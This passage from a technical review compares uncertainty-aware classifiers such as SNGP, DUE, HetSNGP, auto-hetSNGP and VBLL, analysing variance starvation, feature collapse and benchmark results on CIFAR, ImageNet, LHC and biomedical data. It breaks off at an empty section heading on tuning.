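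The bound was 3 for CIFAR-10, the lowest value that still gave good accuracy. This is tighter than SNGP's 6 but far too loose for the distance-preservation theorem, which needs each block's correction to stretch distances by a factor below 1. A residual block in this network has two convolutions and two batch normalizations, so its correction could stretch a distance by up to $3^4 = 81$. The bound limits how much the network can stretch distances, but without a lower bound as well, the network could still collapse them.

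Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee correct uncertainty estimates, and point in particular to the layers that reduce the image's resolution. They considered reversible networks, which can give a full guarantee, but found that they use much more memory and can be difficult to train.

### Why ten inducing points are enough

Ten inducing points were enough for DUE on CIFAR-10. Increasing the number to 1,000 lowered accuracy from 95.6% to 95.5% and improved the negative log-likelihood only from 0.187 to 0.180. With ten points, one pass through the training data took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for the same network with a softmax output.

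Ten inducing points would summarize 50,000 images very poorly in pixel space, but a trained network gathers the images of each class together in feature space, so most of them give the GP the same information. Terenin (2022), in *Gaussian Processes and Statistical Decision-making in Non-Euclidean Spaces*, notes that inducing points are particularly effective for large datasets that are redundant in this way. In some settings, the number of points needed grows only logarithmically with the number of examples.

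The comparison of 10 inducing points with 1,000 measured only accuracy and likelihood on CIFAR-10 test images. Van Amersfoort and colleagues warn that test likelihood is not a useful guide when features may have collapsed. More inducing points might still improve the detection of unfamiliar images.

### How random features run out of uncertainty

With the hidden layers fixed, SNGP's output layer is a linear model with $D$ unknown weights, one for each cosine. Each cosine extends across the whole feature space, so once the data determine all the weights, they determine the function everywhere, even far from the training examples.

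An idealized case shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the layer performs regression, so that every training example has a weight of 1, and suppose the examples are so varied that they cover all $D$ directions evenly. Each of the $n$ examples then adds about $I/D$ to the precision matrix. With a ridge of 1, the precision matrix is $(1+n/D)I$, and the variance at any input is about

$$\frac{1}{1+n/D}.$$

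For $D = 1024$, the variance is 0.51 with a thousand examples and 0.001 with a million. A smaller ridge does not help. With a ridge of 0.001, the variance is 1,000 before any data arrive but still 0.001 after a million examples. The formula also gives familiar and unfamiliar inputs the same variance, so in this case the variance cannot be used to tell them apart.

The variance shrinks more slowly with real features because they do not cover all directions evenly. It falls substantially in a direction only when the examples' total contribution in that direction exceeds the ridge. Suppose that, on average, half of each example's contribution lies in one direction, a quarter in a second, an eighth in a third and so on. Each doubling of the data then raises the total above the ridge in only about one more direction. The table shows the average variance far from the data in both cases, with 1,024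 cosines and a ridge of 1.

| Training examples | Features spread evenly | Contribution halves with each direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.991 |
| 50,000 | 0.02 | 0.985 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.981 |

The second column of figures better matches a classifier whose features form a few tight clusters. The figures are averages over far-away inputs, so an individual unfamiliar input could still have low variance if it lies mostly in directions that the training data have already determined.

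In classification, each example is weighted by $p(1-p)$, so variance shrinks even more slowly when predictions are confident. A million examples with predictions of 0.999 count as about a thousand, which gives a variance of 0.51 in the evenly spread case. But the variance at the training examples is also 0.51, so the two kinds of input are no easier to distinguish.

The calculation assumes that the precision matrix is computed from the exact sum over the training set. With the moving average that Liu's group used in 2020, the matrix stays close to the contribution of one batch, so the variance does not keep shrinking as the dataset grows. In the evenly spread case, the variance would still be the same for familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

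An inducing-point GP behaves differently because its kernel functions are local. If a single inducing point lies $d$ length-scales from the test input, the variance at the test input is $1-e^{-d^2}$ even when the data have determined the function's value at the inducing point perfectly. This variance is 0.98 at a distance of 2 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3, and it does not depend on the number of training examples. Terenin describes the inducing points' contribution as a correction to the prior that fades to zero away from the data.

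Even an exact GP with an RBF kernel slowly becomes more certain outside its data as examples accumulate. The functions in its prior are so smooth that knowing one very precisely in one region gives some information about its values in the next. With random cosine features, certainty outside the data increases much faster and extends much further.

### Tests of the effect

Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a regression task with one input dimension and a gap in the training data between −3 and 3. They trained SNGP with the exact covariance and a ridge of 1. With 1,000 examples, its uncertainty in the gap was large. With a million, its uncertainty in the gap was indistinguishable from its uncertainty among the training data. DUE, with 20 inducing points, was about equally uncertain in the gap at both dataset sizes.

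Researchers who use GPs to choose experiments had already encountered this problem. In *Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces*, Wang, Gehring and colleagues (2017) approximated a one-dimensional GP with 1,000 random cosines. The confidence bounds were reasonable with 100 observations, but worse with 1,000 and worse again with 5,000, where an exact GP still gave proper bounds. They called the problem variance starvation and found that it becomes serious when the number of observations approaches or exceeds the number of cosines.

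That threshold is only a rough guide. *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2020) shows visible deterioration with 1,000 observations and 2,000 cosines. In one of Terenin's examples, ten observations were enough to cause considerable error. The mean oscillated, and the error bars grew too slowly away from the data. Terenin considers the name misleading, because the same lack of capacity can also make the error bars far too wide.

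Later work has confirmed the effect. *Trigonometric Quadrature Fourier Features for Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (2023) compared several approximations with an exact GP on 5,000 examples and found that random cosines severely underestimated the uncertainty. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) shows the same failure with 500 cosines, and *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still lists it as a weakness of the method. The objection is therefore well founded for GP regression, but these demonstrations do not use the clustered features of a trained classifier, so the problem is probably less severe for SNGP's usual tasks.

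Adding more cosines helps, but Wang and colleagues point out that the number needed for a good approximation generally grows with the number of observations. Using one cosine for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would give a precision matrix with 2.5 billion entries, as large as the exact kernel matrix that SNGP was designed to avoid.

### CIFAR-10 against house numbers

The main image test was to train on CIFAR-10 and detect SVHN's house numbers as unfamiliar. All models in the table use a Wide ResNet, and the figures are averages over five runs. SV-DKL here uses DUE's constrained network instead of its original one.

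| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 96.2% | 0.932 | 1 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 1 |
| DUQ | 94.9% | 0.940 | 3.5 |
| DUE | 95.6% | 0.958 | 1 |
| SV-DKL with DUE's constraints | 95.7% | 0.959 | 2 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96.6% | 0.967 | 5 |

DUE detected the house numbers better than SNGP and nearly as well as the ensemble, but with slightly lower accuracy. Its lead of 0.018 over SNGP is a little more than twice the standard error of the difference, and the ensemble's lead of 0.009 over DUE is within the noise. DUE's expected calibration error (ECE) on clean images was 0.018, the same as Liu's group had reported for SNGP in 2020.

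Van Amersfoort and colleagues interpret the result as a practical benefit of inducing points. SV-DKL's equally good score supports this interpretation, since SV-DKL also uses inducing points, though it arranges them differently. But DUE differs from SNGP in constraining batch normalization as well as in its output layer, and the experiment did not separate the effects of these two changes. It also did not vary the number of training images, so it cannot show whether SNGP's lower score came from the variance shrinking as data accumulate.

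In 2022, Liu and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.960 for SNGP on the same pair of datasets, and 0.947 for an ensemble of ten models. They scored uncertainty by the highest class probability, whereas the Oxford experiment used entropy, and their training settings also differed. The two groups' figures for SNGP differ by 0.020, which is more than the 0.018 difference between DUE and SNGP in the Oxford experiment. Together, the results do not show that either approximation is better at this task.

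### What the constraint contributed

Van Amersfoort and colleagues also trained the two older deep kernel models with and without a constrained network, because they expected the training objective to encourage feature collapse.

| Model | AUROC, constrained | AUROC, unconstrained | Accuracy, constrained | Accuracy, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.959 | 0.498 | 95.7% | 93.6% |
| GPDNN | 0.958 | 0.876 | 95.6% | 93.7% |

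Without the constraint, SV-DKL did no better than guessing. Van Amersfoort and colleagues conclude that the constraint is crucial, but the unconstrained models used VGG-19, an older design without residual connections, while the constrained ones used a Wide ResNet. The comparison therefore changes both the architecture and the constraint, and the difference in accuracy suggests that the architecture matters. The missing control is a Wide ResNet with inducing points and no spectral normalization.

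The closest available substitute is DNN-GP, an unconstrained Wide ResNet with a random-feature layer. It did about as well as SNGP on this test in 2022. If inducing points behave similarly, much of the improvement in the table came from the residual network rather than the cap on its weights.

The constraint also cannot explain why SV-DKL did so much worse than GPDNN when both used VGG-19. Part of the reason may be that SV-DKL gives each of its GPs a single feature, so it can miss new combinations of familiar values. If the training data contain the feature pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, each coordinate of (1, 1) looks familiar even though the pair is new. GPDNN applies its kernel to the whole feature vector, so it would detect the new pair. But SV-DKL did very well on the constrained network, so its performance depends heavily on how the features are arranged.

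A two-dimensional test with two crescent-shaped classes has a similar flaw. GPDNN was certain far from the training data and DUE was not, but GPDNN used an ordinary fully connected network, while DUE's network had both residual connections and spectral normalization.

### The reply from SNGP's developers

The one-dimensional regression test in the 2022 SNGP paper is a partial reply to the Oxford group because it uses the same kind of two-cluster data. The inducing-point GP predicted a negative mean between and beyond the clusters, while the random-feature GP's mean returned towards zero with some ripples. Liu and colleagues added that a more modern treatment of inducing points might fix the problem.

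This does not answer the objection about shrinking variance, because the comparison included an exact GP and so must have used a fairly small dataset, while variance starvation becomes severe on large ones. The negative mean may simply be a learned constant. DUE learns a constant mean for each output, and its predicted mean returns to that constant far from the inducing points. If the inducing-point GP in the 2022 comparison had the same setting, a negative mean away from the data would be normal.

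The ripples come from the random error in the approximate kernel. Pairing each cosine with a sine reduces this error for nearby points but hardly at all for distant ones, according to the formulas in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features* (2015).

SNGP's difficulty comes from replacing the GP with waves, which leaves the model with only $D$ unknowns. Waves can work well when the GP is kept. *Variational Fourier features for Gaussian processes* (2016) keeps the original GP and uses waves only to summarize its posterior, in place of inducing points. On a solar irradiance record with several segments removed, this method did better than inducing points when each had 50 components. It is best suited to inputs with few dimensions, so it would not work directly on 640 features.

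### The cost of many classes

Liu and colleagues also replied that DUE and similar models required too much computation for tasks with as many classes as ImageNet. SNGP had already handled all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

A rough calculation supports them for DUE as published. Suppose ImageNet needs at least one inducing point per class, or 1,000 in all. DUE learns a separate covariance matrix for each class, so it would need a thousand matrices with a million entries each. These would take up 4 gigabytes in single precision, not counting the gradients stored during training. Each class also has its own length-scale, so every training step would have to factorize a thousand different kernel matrices, whereas SNGP inverts one shared matrix once, after training.

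Sharing one covariance among the classes would reduce the memory for these matrices from 4 gigabytes to 4 megabytes. *Inverse-Free Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (2026) does this for deep GPs, which stack several GPs in layers, and notes that it makes the approximation less flexible. The models still matched the standard method in the paper's tests. SNGP makes a similar compromise on ImageNet by giving every class the same variance. The obstacle may therefore be DUE's design more than inducing points in general.

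Researchers have been slow to publish tests at that scale. In the original SV-DKL paper, Wilson and colleagues used only 20 randomly selected ImageNet categories, on which the model raised accuracy from 68.8% to 70.7%. *Onsager-Machlup Posterior Transport for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2026) goes up to the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, using a two-layer GP with 128 inducing points in each layer. It computes the image features once with a frozen, pre-trained ResNet-50, which avoids the computation needed to train the network and the GP together.

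## 2021 to 2026: variants that model label noise and learn the output distribution

SNGP's variance measures uncertainty from a lack of training data but not from label noise, and some inputs have far more label noise than others. For example, more than 100 of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, which people often confuse when they label photographs. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (Fortuin, Collier and colleagues, 2021) added a model of this noise to SNGP. The result is called HetSNGP, after "heteroscedastic", the statistical term for noise whose size varies.

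An ordinary softmax already learns some of the label noise, but an explicit noise model is meant to let the network give less weight to doubtful labels instead of fitting them.

### HetSNGP: two variances in one logit

HetSNGP draws a function $f_k$ for each class $k$ from the same approximate GP as SNGP. It then adds Gaussian noise, and the class with the highest noisy logit becomes the label:

$$f_k \sim \mathcal{GP}(0,\text{RBF}), \qquad u(x) \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(f(x),\,\Omega(x)\bigr), \qquad y = \arg\max_k u_k(x)$$

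The noise covariance $\Omega(x)$ depends on the input and links the classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes it has 500,500 distinct entries, too many to predict for every image, so HetSNGP uses a low-rank form:

$$\Omega(x) = V(x)V(x)^\top + \text{diag}\bigl(d(x)^2\bigr)$$

$V(x)$ has one row per class and only $R$ columns. With $R = 15$, a linear layer must compute 16,000 numbers per image from the features.

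Suppose a photograph has mean logits of 3 for husky, 1 for malamute and −4 for truck. Let $R = 1$, so the classes share one noise variable, with coefficients 2, −2 and 0. Husky then has the highest logit 69% of the time, malamute 31%, and truck never. If the noise were independent across classes but still put malamute above husky equally often, truck would have the highest logit about 2% of the time.

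To make a prediction, HetSNGP draws many sets of logits

$$u_k = \varphi(x)^\top\beta_k + d_k(x)\,\epsilon_k + V_k(x)\,\gamma,$$

applies a softmax with a temperature to each set and averages the results. The weights $\beta_k$ come from SNGP's Laplace posterior, and $\epsilon_k$ and $\gamma$ are standard normal noise. The variance of each logit is therefore a sum:

$$\varphi(x)^\top\Sigma_k\,\varphi(x) + d_k(x)^2 + \lVert V_k(x)\rVert^2$$

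Fortuin and colleagues expect the GP term to dominate far from the training data and the noise terms to dominate near it, but this depends on the sizes of the terms. With the ridge of 1 in their formulas, the GP term cannot exceed about 1. A familiar but ambiguous husky might have a GP variance of 0.1 and a noise variance of 4, for a total of 4.1, while an unfamiliar image with a GP variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5 would total only 1.5. When using HetSNGP to find unfamiliar inputs, it therefore helps to look at the GP term separately.

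They also write that predictions become uniform far from the data because the GP's mean is zero. This is true only if the noise is similar in every class, and nothing in training controls the noise layer's output on unfamiliar inputs. For example, if three classes each have a GP variance of 1 and only the first has added noise, with a variance of 100, the first class has the largest sampled logit 48% of the time and the others 26% each.

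### What the noise model improved

The ImageNet experiment used a ResNet-50 and tested each component separately, so it works as an ablation. ImageNet-A is a set of unaltered photographs that ordinary networks nearly always misclassify.

| ImageNet test | Plain network | Noise model only | SNGP | HetSNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.9% | 77.1% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| ECE | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.033 |
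| Accuracy, corrupted images | 41.9% | 42.4% | 42.0% | 42.8% |
| ECE, corrupted images | 0.096 | 0.111 | 0.046 | 0.085 |
| Accuracy, ImageNet-A | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

The noise model raised accuracy on clean images by 1.2 percentage points, with or without SNGP. But it cancelled SNGP's improvement in calibration on clean images and much of it on corrupted ones. Changing the softmax temperature did not fix this, as the lowest ECE in that test was 0.026, still nearly twice SNGP's. HetSNGP is therefore more accurate than SNGP on noisy labels but less well calibrated.

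The low-rank approximation seems harmless, since two columns worked as well as 50. A hundred samples per prediction were enough, but using only five reduced accuracy to 70.4%.

The CIFAR-100 experiment provides little evidence about how well the methods detect unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, every method had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.51, which is no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues had reported about 0.80 for both SNGP and a plain network on the same pair of datasets, so the test or the uncertainty score probably had a problem. HetSNGP had the highest accuracy on corrupted images (47.1%, compared with 46.6% for SNGP), but its negative log-likelihood on clean images was the worst of the four models that shared this design (0.856, compared with 0.762 for SNGP).

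Fortuin and colleagues also trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-21k, which has 21,843 classes. A linear layer producing all of $V(x)$ with 50 columns would need over 800 million weights. They instead used a fixed matrix and let the input rescale only its rows, which needs about 18 million. HetSNGP was the most accurate model on all five other ImageNet test sets. On corrupted images it reached 61.3%, compared with 60.2% for SNGP and 60.3% for the plain network.

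The models did not use distance-aware variance, so it cannot explain that result. SNGP and HetSNGP underfitted when the group sampled from the GP posterior, so it used only the most probable output weights. The group also left out spectral normalization, which it considered unnecessary for this architecture. These changes reduced SNGP to a layer of random cosines. Training HetSNGP took about 30% longer per image than training either SNGP or the plain network.

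The order in which HetSNGP adds its two kinds of uncertainty may matter. Fortuin's group reports that in other arrangements the noise layer accounted for as much of the uncertainty as possible and left little to the GP. The group published no figures for those arrangements, so this reason for the order remains untested.

### A version that tunes itself, for the Large Hadron Collider

HetSNGP adds a temperature to SNGP's existing settings, and tuning them by hand requires many training runs. *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction* (El-Bachir, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) introduces auto-hetSNGP, a version intended to learn such settings during training.

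Their application comes from accelerator physics. In a circular accelerator such as CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), particles that start too far from the ideal orbit are eventually lost. The dynamic aperture is the region of starting conditions from which particles stay in the machine for a set number of turns. Physicists map it by simulating individual particles, which takes a lot of computing time. They could use a classifier that predicts the stable region, and indicates where its predictions are uncertain, to choose which particles to simulate.

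El-Bachir and colleagues first note that dividing the logits by a temperature $\tau$ is equivalent to giving the output weights a prior standard deviation of $1/\tau$. The temperature is then a prior variance, and the model can have one for each class:

$$\beta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{\beta,k}^2 I), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{\epsilon,k}^2), \qquad \gamma_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{\gamma,j}^2)$$

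A class with a weak signal or few examples can then be regularized more or less than the others. Only $\sigma_{\beta,k}$ adds flexibility in the published model, because the linear noise layer can absorb the other two by rescaling its weights.

The method learns these variances by empirical Bayes, which means choosing the prior that makes the observed labels most probable. Let $\theta$ stand for $\beta$, $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$, and let $\psi$ stand for everything else, including the hidden layers and the variances. Training maximizes the marginal likelihood, estimated from $S$ random draws from the prior:

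$$p(y\mid\psi) = \int p(y\mid\theta,\psi)\,p(\theta\mid\psi)\,d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\prod_i p\bigl(y_i\mid\theta^{(s)},\psi\bigr)$$

With $\psi$ fixed, Newton's method then finds the most probable $\theta$, and predictions use samples from a Laplace approximation around it. Only the network's architecture and the spectral normalization bound still need tuning by hand.

One weakness of this procedure is that a few of the 2,048 draws probably dominate each training step. For each draw, the procedure multiplies the probabilities of all the examples in a batch, 512 in the LHC experiment, and then averages these products over the draws. A draw whose log-likelihood is higher by only 0.02 per example therefore gets about 28,000 times the weight.

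The formulas also use the same $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$ for every training example, whereas HetSNGP's noise is independent between examples. Shared variables act like extra output weights, whose posterior variance shrinks as data accumulate. As written, the model therefore no longer represents label noise that more data cannot remove.

The training set contained 1,065,273 simulated particles, 45% of them stable, each with 157 features describing its starting position and the accelerator settings. The test set contained 131,593 particles. The baselines were Monte Carlo dropout with five passes and deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU). DDU trains a spectrally normalized residual network with a softmax, then fits one Gaussian per class to the network's features. An input counts as unfamiliar if these Gaussians have low density there.

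| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy, stable particles | ECE | Best training epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96.14% | 94.98% | 0.020 | 114 |
| DDU | 97.00% | 96.83% | 0.016 | 114 |
| auto-hetSNGP | 96.82% | 96.34% | 0.019 | 39 |

DDU was slightly better on both overall accuracy and calibration, but each figure comes from a single training run, so the order could change with another random seed. Auto-hetSNGP needed about a third as many passes through the data, but it is unclear whether it trained faster, because every step used 2,048 draws and the paper gives no training times.

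El-Bachir and colleagues prefer auto-hetSNGP because of its uncertainty maps for three accelerator configurations. Its uncertainty was highest along the edge of the stable region, where classification is hardest. DDU's uncertainty was unexpectedly high well inside the stable region in two configurations and inside the unstable region in the third. But the maps plot predictive variance for auto-hetSNGP and feature density for DDU. Feature density measures how unfamiliar an input is, so there is no reason to expect it to highlight a boundary with plenty of training data on both sides. Using the entropy of DDU's softmax would have made the comparison fairer.

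Automatic tuning is convenient, but there is little evidence that it improves predictions. The LHC experiment did not include ordinary HetSNGP or SNGP, so it did not test whether learning the variances helped. The only comparison with those models is on a toy problem with two noisy circles and 500 test points. Auto-hetSNGP scored 86.4% and HetSNGP 80.0% at one noise level. At the other three levels they differed by 2 points or less, and HetSNGP was ahead when the noise was greatest.

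### Learning the output distribution during training

SNGP trains its output weights first and works out their covariance afterwards. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, learn both together. Their layer, VBLL, applies ordinary linear output weights to the features $h$ and keeps a Gaussian $q$ over the weights of each class, with mean $\bar w_k$ and covariance $S_k$. Gradient descent adjusts these along with the hidden layers to maximize

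$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\bar w_{y_i}^\top h_i - \log\sum_k \exp\left(\bar w_k^\top h_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(h_i^\top S_k h_i + \sigma_k^2\bigr)\right)\right] - \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

minus penalties on the other parameters. Here $p$ is the prior over the output weights, and $\sigma_k^2$ is a noise variance that, unlike HetSNGP's, is the same for every input. Without the variance terms, the bracket is the usual softmax log-likelihood. The extra half of the variance comes from averaging $e^g$ over a Gaussian. The objective is a lower bound on the ELBO, so training needs no random samples.

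The variance terms push $S_k$ down at the training inputs, while the KL term holds it near the prior. Setting the derivative with respect to $S_k$ to zero shows where they balance, for a prior variance of $1/r$:

$$S_k^{-1} = rI + \sum_i \tilde p_{ik}\,h_i h_i^\top$$

This is SNGP's precision matrix with ordinary features instead of cosines and a weight of $\tilde p$ instead of $p(1-p)$, where $\tilde p$ is the softmax probability including the variance terms. Confident examples therefore count almost fully for the predicted class. If 100 examples share a unit-length feature vector and have predictions of 0.99, then with a ridge of 1 the variance of that class's logit is 0.01, compared with 0.50 in SNGP. This weighting suits a measure of familiarity, but it understates the uncertainty about the logit because the bound is loose.

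VBLL needs no final pass through the data and no matrix inversion. Its covariance is available throughout training, which is useful when the model is used to choose the next training examples. On CIFAR-10, it added 5% to the training time per batch. With a ResNet-50's 2,048 features, a full covariance for every ImageNet class would be too large, requiring about 2 billion parameters in total, so Hofman and colleagues use diagonal covariances.

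### What VBLL loses without a distance-based kernel

As in earlier Bayesian linear layers, VBLL's variance, $h^\top S_k h$, does not measure distance from the training examples. Suppose a two-class model has a single logit, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.01 at the training features (1, 0). At (10, 0) the mean is 20 and the variance is 1, so the model is almost certain, and it never becomes less certain as the features move further in that direction. With an RBF kernel, the model would become uncertain far from the training examples.

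Harrison and colleagues found that VBLL's uncertainty far from the data also differed between two standard optimizers. A likely reason is that only the KL term acts on directions the training data do not cover, and its $1/N$ weight makes it very weak.

A linear layer can still behave well on simple problems. In a toy test in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026), the variance of a last-layer method fitted after training rose with distance from the data, as SNGP's did, though the test covered only a small margin around the training data. VBLL also does not prevent feature collapse, because it leaves the hidden layers unconstrained. *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) argues that VBLL needs distance-preserving features as much as SNGP does, and pairs VBLL with a fine-tuning method meant to avoid compressing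 features.

VBLL matched SNGP at detecting unfamiliar inputs on the usual image tests, despite these gaps. All the models in the table use a Wide ResNet 28-10. The last two columns show methods applied to an ordinary network after training.

| Test | SNGP | VBLL | VBLL, after training | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10 against house numbers, AUROC | 0.960 | 0.969 | 0.943 | 0.965 |
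| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, AUROC | 0.902 | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.898 |
| CIFAR-100, ECE | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.063 | 0.210 |
| CIFAR-100, negative log-likelihood | 0.761 | 0.913 | 0.831 | 1.048 |
| CIFAR-100 against house numbers, AUROC | 0.846 | 0.849 | 0.843 | 0.834 |

Harrison and colleagues also report higher CIFAR-10 accuracy for VBLL than for SNGP, 96.4% compared with 95.7%. The SNGP figures match those in the 2022 SNGP paper, so they apparently come from that paper's training runs. The ordinary networks that Harrison's group trained for the last two columns also reached 96.3% to 96.4%, which suggests that the training procedure, not VBLL, produced the gain.

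The two VBLL columns show that learning the distribution during training improved the detection of house numbers on CIFAR-10 and calibration on CIFAR-100, but worsened the likelihood on CIFAR-100.

One variant of VBLL measures distance in feature space by fitting a Gaussian to each class's features during training. Its AUROC was 0.925 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers and 0.804 for distinguishing it from CIFAR-100, compared with 0.946 and 0.893 for a plain network. Refitting the Gaussians after training raised its scores to roughly the plain network's level. Measuring distance is therefore not enough if the Gaussians fit the features poorly.

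Later tests by other groups found smaller benefits. In *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026) trained several output layers on frozen Wide ResNet features. On CIFAR-100, VBLL had a slightly lower ECE than an ordinary output network (0.054 compared with 0.056) but a worse negative log-likelihood (0.818 compared with 0.782). On CIFAR-10, VBLL was better on both measures. On a set of small regression problems, it had the worst average rank of eight methods for likelihood. Its scores varied enormously between data splits, so a few unstable runs may explain that ranking. Harrison's group had needed to limit gradient size to keep regression training stable.

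An ordinary softmax with a single temperature can do about as well as VBLL when the features are good. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) compared the two on CIFAR-100, using frozen features from the large pre-trained image model DINOv3. VBLL had a negative log-likelihood of 0.193, and the temperature-scaled softmax had 0.188.

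## 2021 to 2026: independent tests

Most of the results so far come from groups testing their own methods. Other groups have had mixed results with SNGP. An early independent study, *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Janis Postels and colleagues, 2022), examined methods that estimate uncertainty in one pass through one network, a family that includes SNGP and DUQ. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that such methods can detect unfamiliar inputs competitively but still be poorly calibrated when the data shift.

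A model can detect shifted inputs and still be overconfident on them, because detection depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. Suppose blur lowers a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 70% and its average confidence from 95% to 85%. Blurred images then tend to get lower confidence than sharp ones, so confidence can be used to detect them, but the classifier is overconfident on them by 15 percentage points.

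### Blood cells and stained tissue

SNGP's best independent results on images come from medicine. In *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification in Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*, Meleti and Nirschl (2026) trained one ResNet-18 from scratch on microscope images of white blood cells and another on images of amyloid plaques (protein deposits in the brain). They tested whether each network's highest class probability was lower for images from other collections. The table gives AUROCs for the plain network and for SNGP.

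| Test images | Blood-cell network: plain | Blood-cell network: SNGP | Plaque network: plain | Plaque network: SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cells (Acevedo) | training set | training set | 0.710 | 0.905 |
| White blood cells (Jung) | 0.957 | 0.981 | 0.497 | 0.856 |
| Amyloid plaques (Wong) | 0.613 | 0.992 | training set | training set |
| Amyloid plaques (Tang) | 0.831 | 0.992 | 0.464 | 0.448 |
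| Colorectal tissue (2016) | 0.488 | 0.971 | 0.703 | 0.879 |
| Colorectal tissue (2018) | 0.394 | 0.998 | 0.664 | 0.845 |
| Heart tissue | 0.386 | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.961 |

Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes improved on the plain network by 0.04 or less in every test except heart tissue, where it reached 0.495. SNGP was 98.1% accurate on blood cells and the plain network was 98.4% accurate; both were 98.5% accurate on plaques. SNGP took 12% longer per image than the plain network on blood cells and 6% longer on plaques, so the 60% overhead that Liu and colleagues measured in 2020 is avoidable.

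These gains are large, but the baseline was very weak. The plain blood-cell network was usually more confident about heart tissue than about blood cells. Most of the tests also pair images that look nothing alike, and comparing average colour might be enough to separate some of them. Meleti and Nirschl did not compare SNGP with an ensemble, a distance score on the plain network's features, or a GP layer without spectral normalization, so the study doesn't show whether SNGP was needed or which part of SNGP helped.

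A hospital is more likely to encounter the same kind of cell photographed in a different laboratory. On the Jung images, which test this case, the plain network already scored 0.957, and SNGP raised the score to 0.981.

Both plaque networks were slightly more confident about Tang's plaques than about their own test images. Meleti and Nirschl point out that the two plaque collections share a task and class labels and look very similar. The AUROC does not show whether the networks classify Tang's images well, which would justify the high confidence, or poorly, which would make it dangerous. Accuracy and calibration error on Tang's images would show this, but the study reports them only for the collection that each network was trained on.

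### Worse than a plain network on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Hofman and colleagues used their *probly* package to compare 23 uncertainty methods with a plain network. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with three random seeds each. SNGP had 1,024 random features, a spectral norm bound of 6 and a ridge of 1.

One of their tasks was selective prediction, in which the model declines to answer on its most uncertain inputs. The score is the average accuracy on the remaining inputs as the share of declined inputs rises from 0% towards 100%. It is higher when the model classifies accurately and when its uncertainty ranks its likely errors well. The other two columns for each dataset give AUROCs for near-OOD and far-OOD images.

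| Model | CIFAR-10: selective | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | ImageNet: selective | ImageNet: near | ImageNet: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.994 | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| SNGP | 0.991 | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| VBLL | 0.994 | 0.812 | 0.861 | 0.917 | 0.683 | 0.708 |
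| Laplace approximation | 0.993 | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| DDU | 0.995 | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

SNGP did worse than the plain network and temperature scaling in every column. On ImageNet, only three of the other 23 models had a lower selective prediction score. Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles for someone who needs good results on every task, and DDU for someone who has the compute for only one network.

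The results also depended heavily on the choice of uncertainty score. The main results use mutual information, which Hofman and colleagues computed for SNGP from 100 sampled sets of logits. They also tried a score based on the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities) and one based on whether the samples agree on the most likely class. The table shows AUROCs for detecting iNaturalist images (photographs of plants and animals) with the ImageNet models.

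| Model | Mutual information | Brier version | Agreement on the top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | 0.781 | 0.567 | 0.506 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.815 | 0.785 | 0.753 |

The agreement score is zero whenever all the samples pick the same class. Hofman and colleagues found that the score failed worst for methods whose samples rarely disagree, including SNGP. If SNGP's samples rarely disagree even on unfamiliar images, the variance of its logits was probably too small to have much effect.

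### How much of this is tuning?

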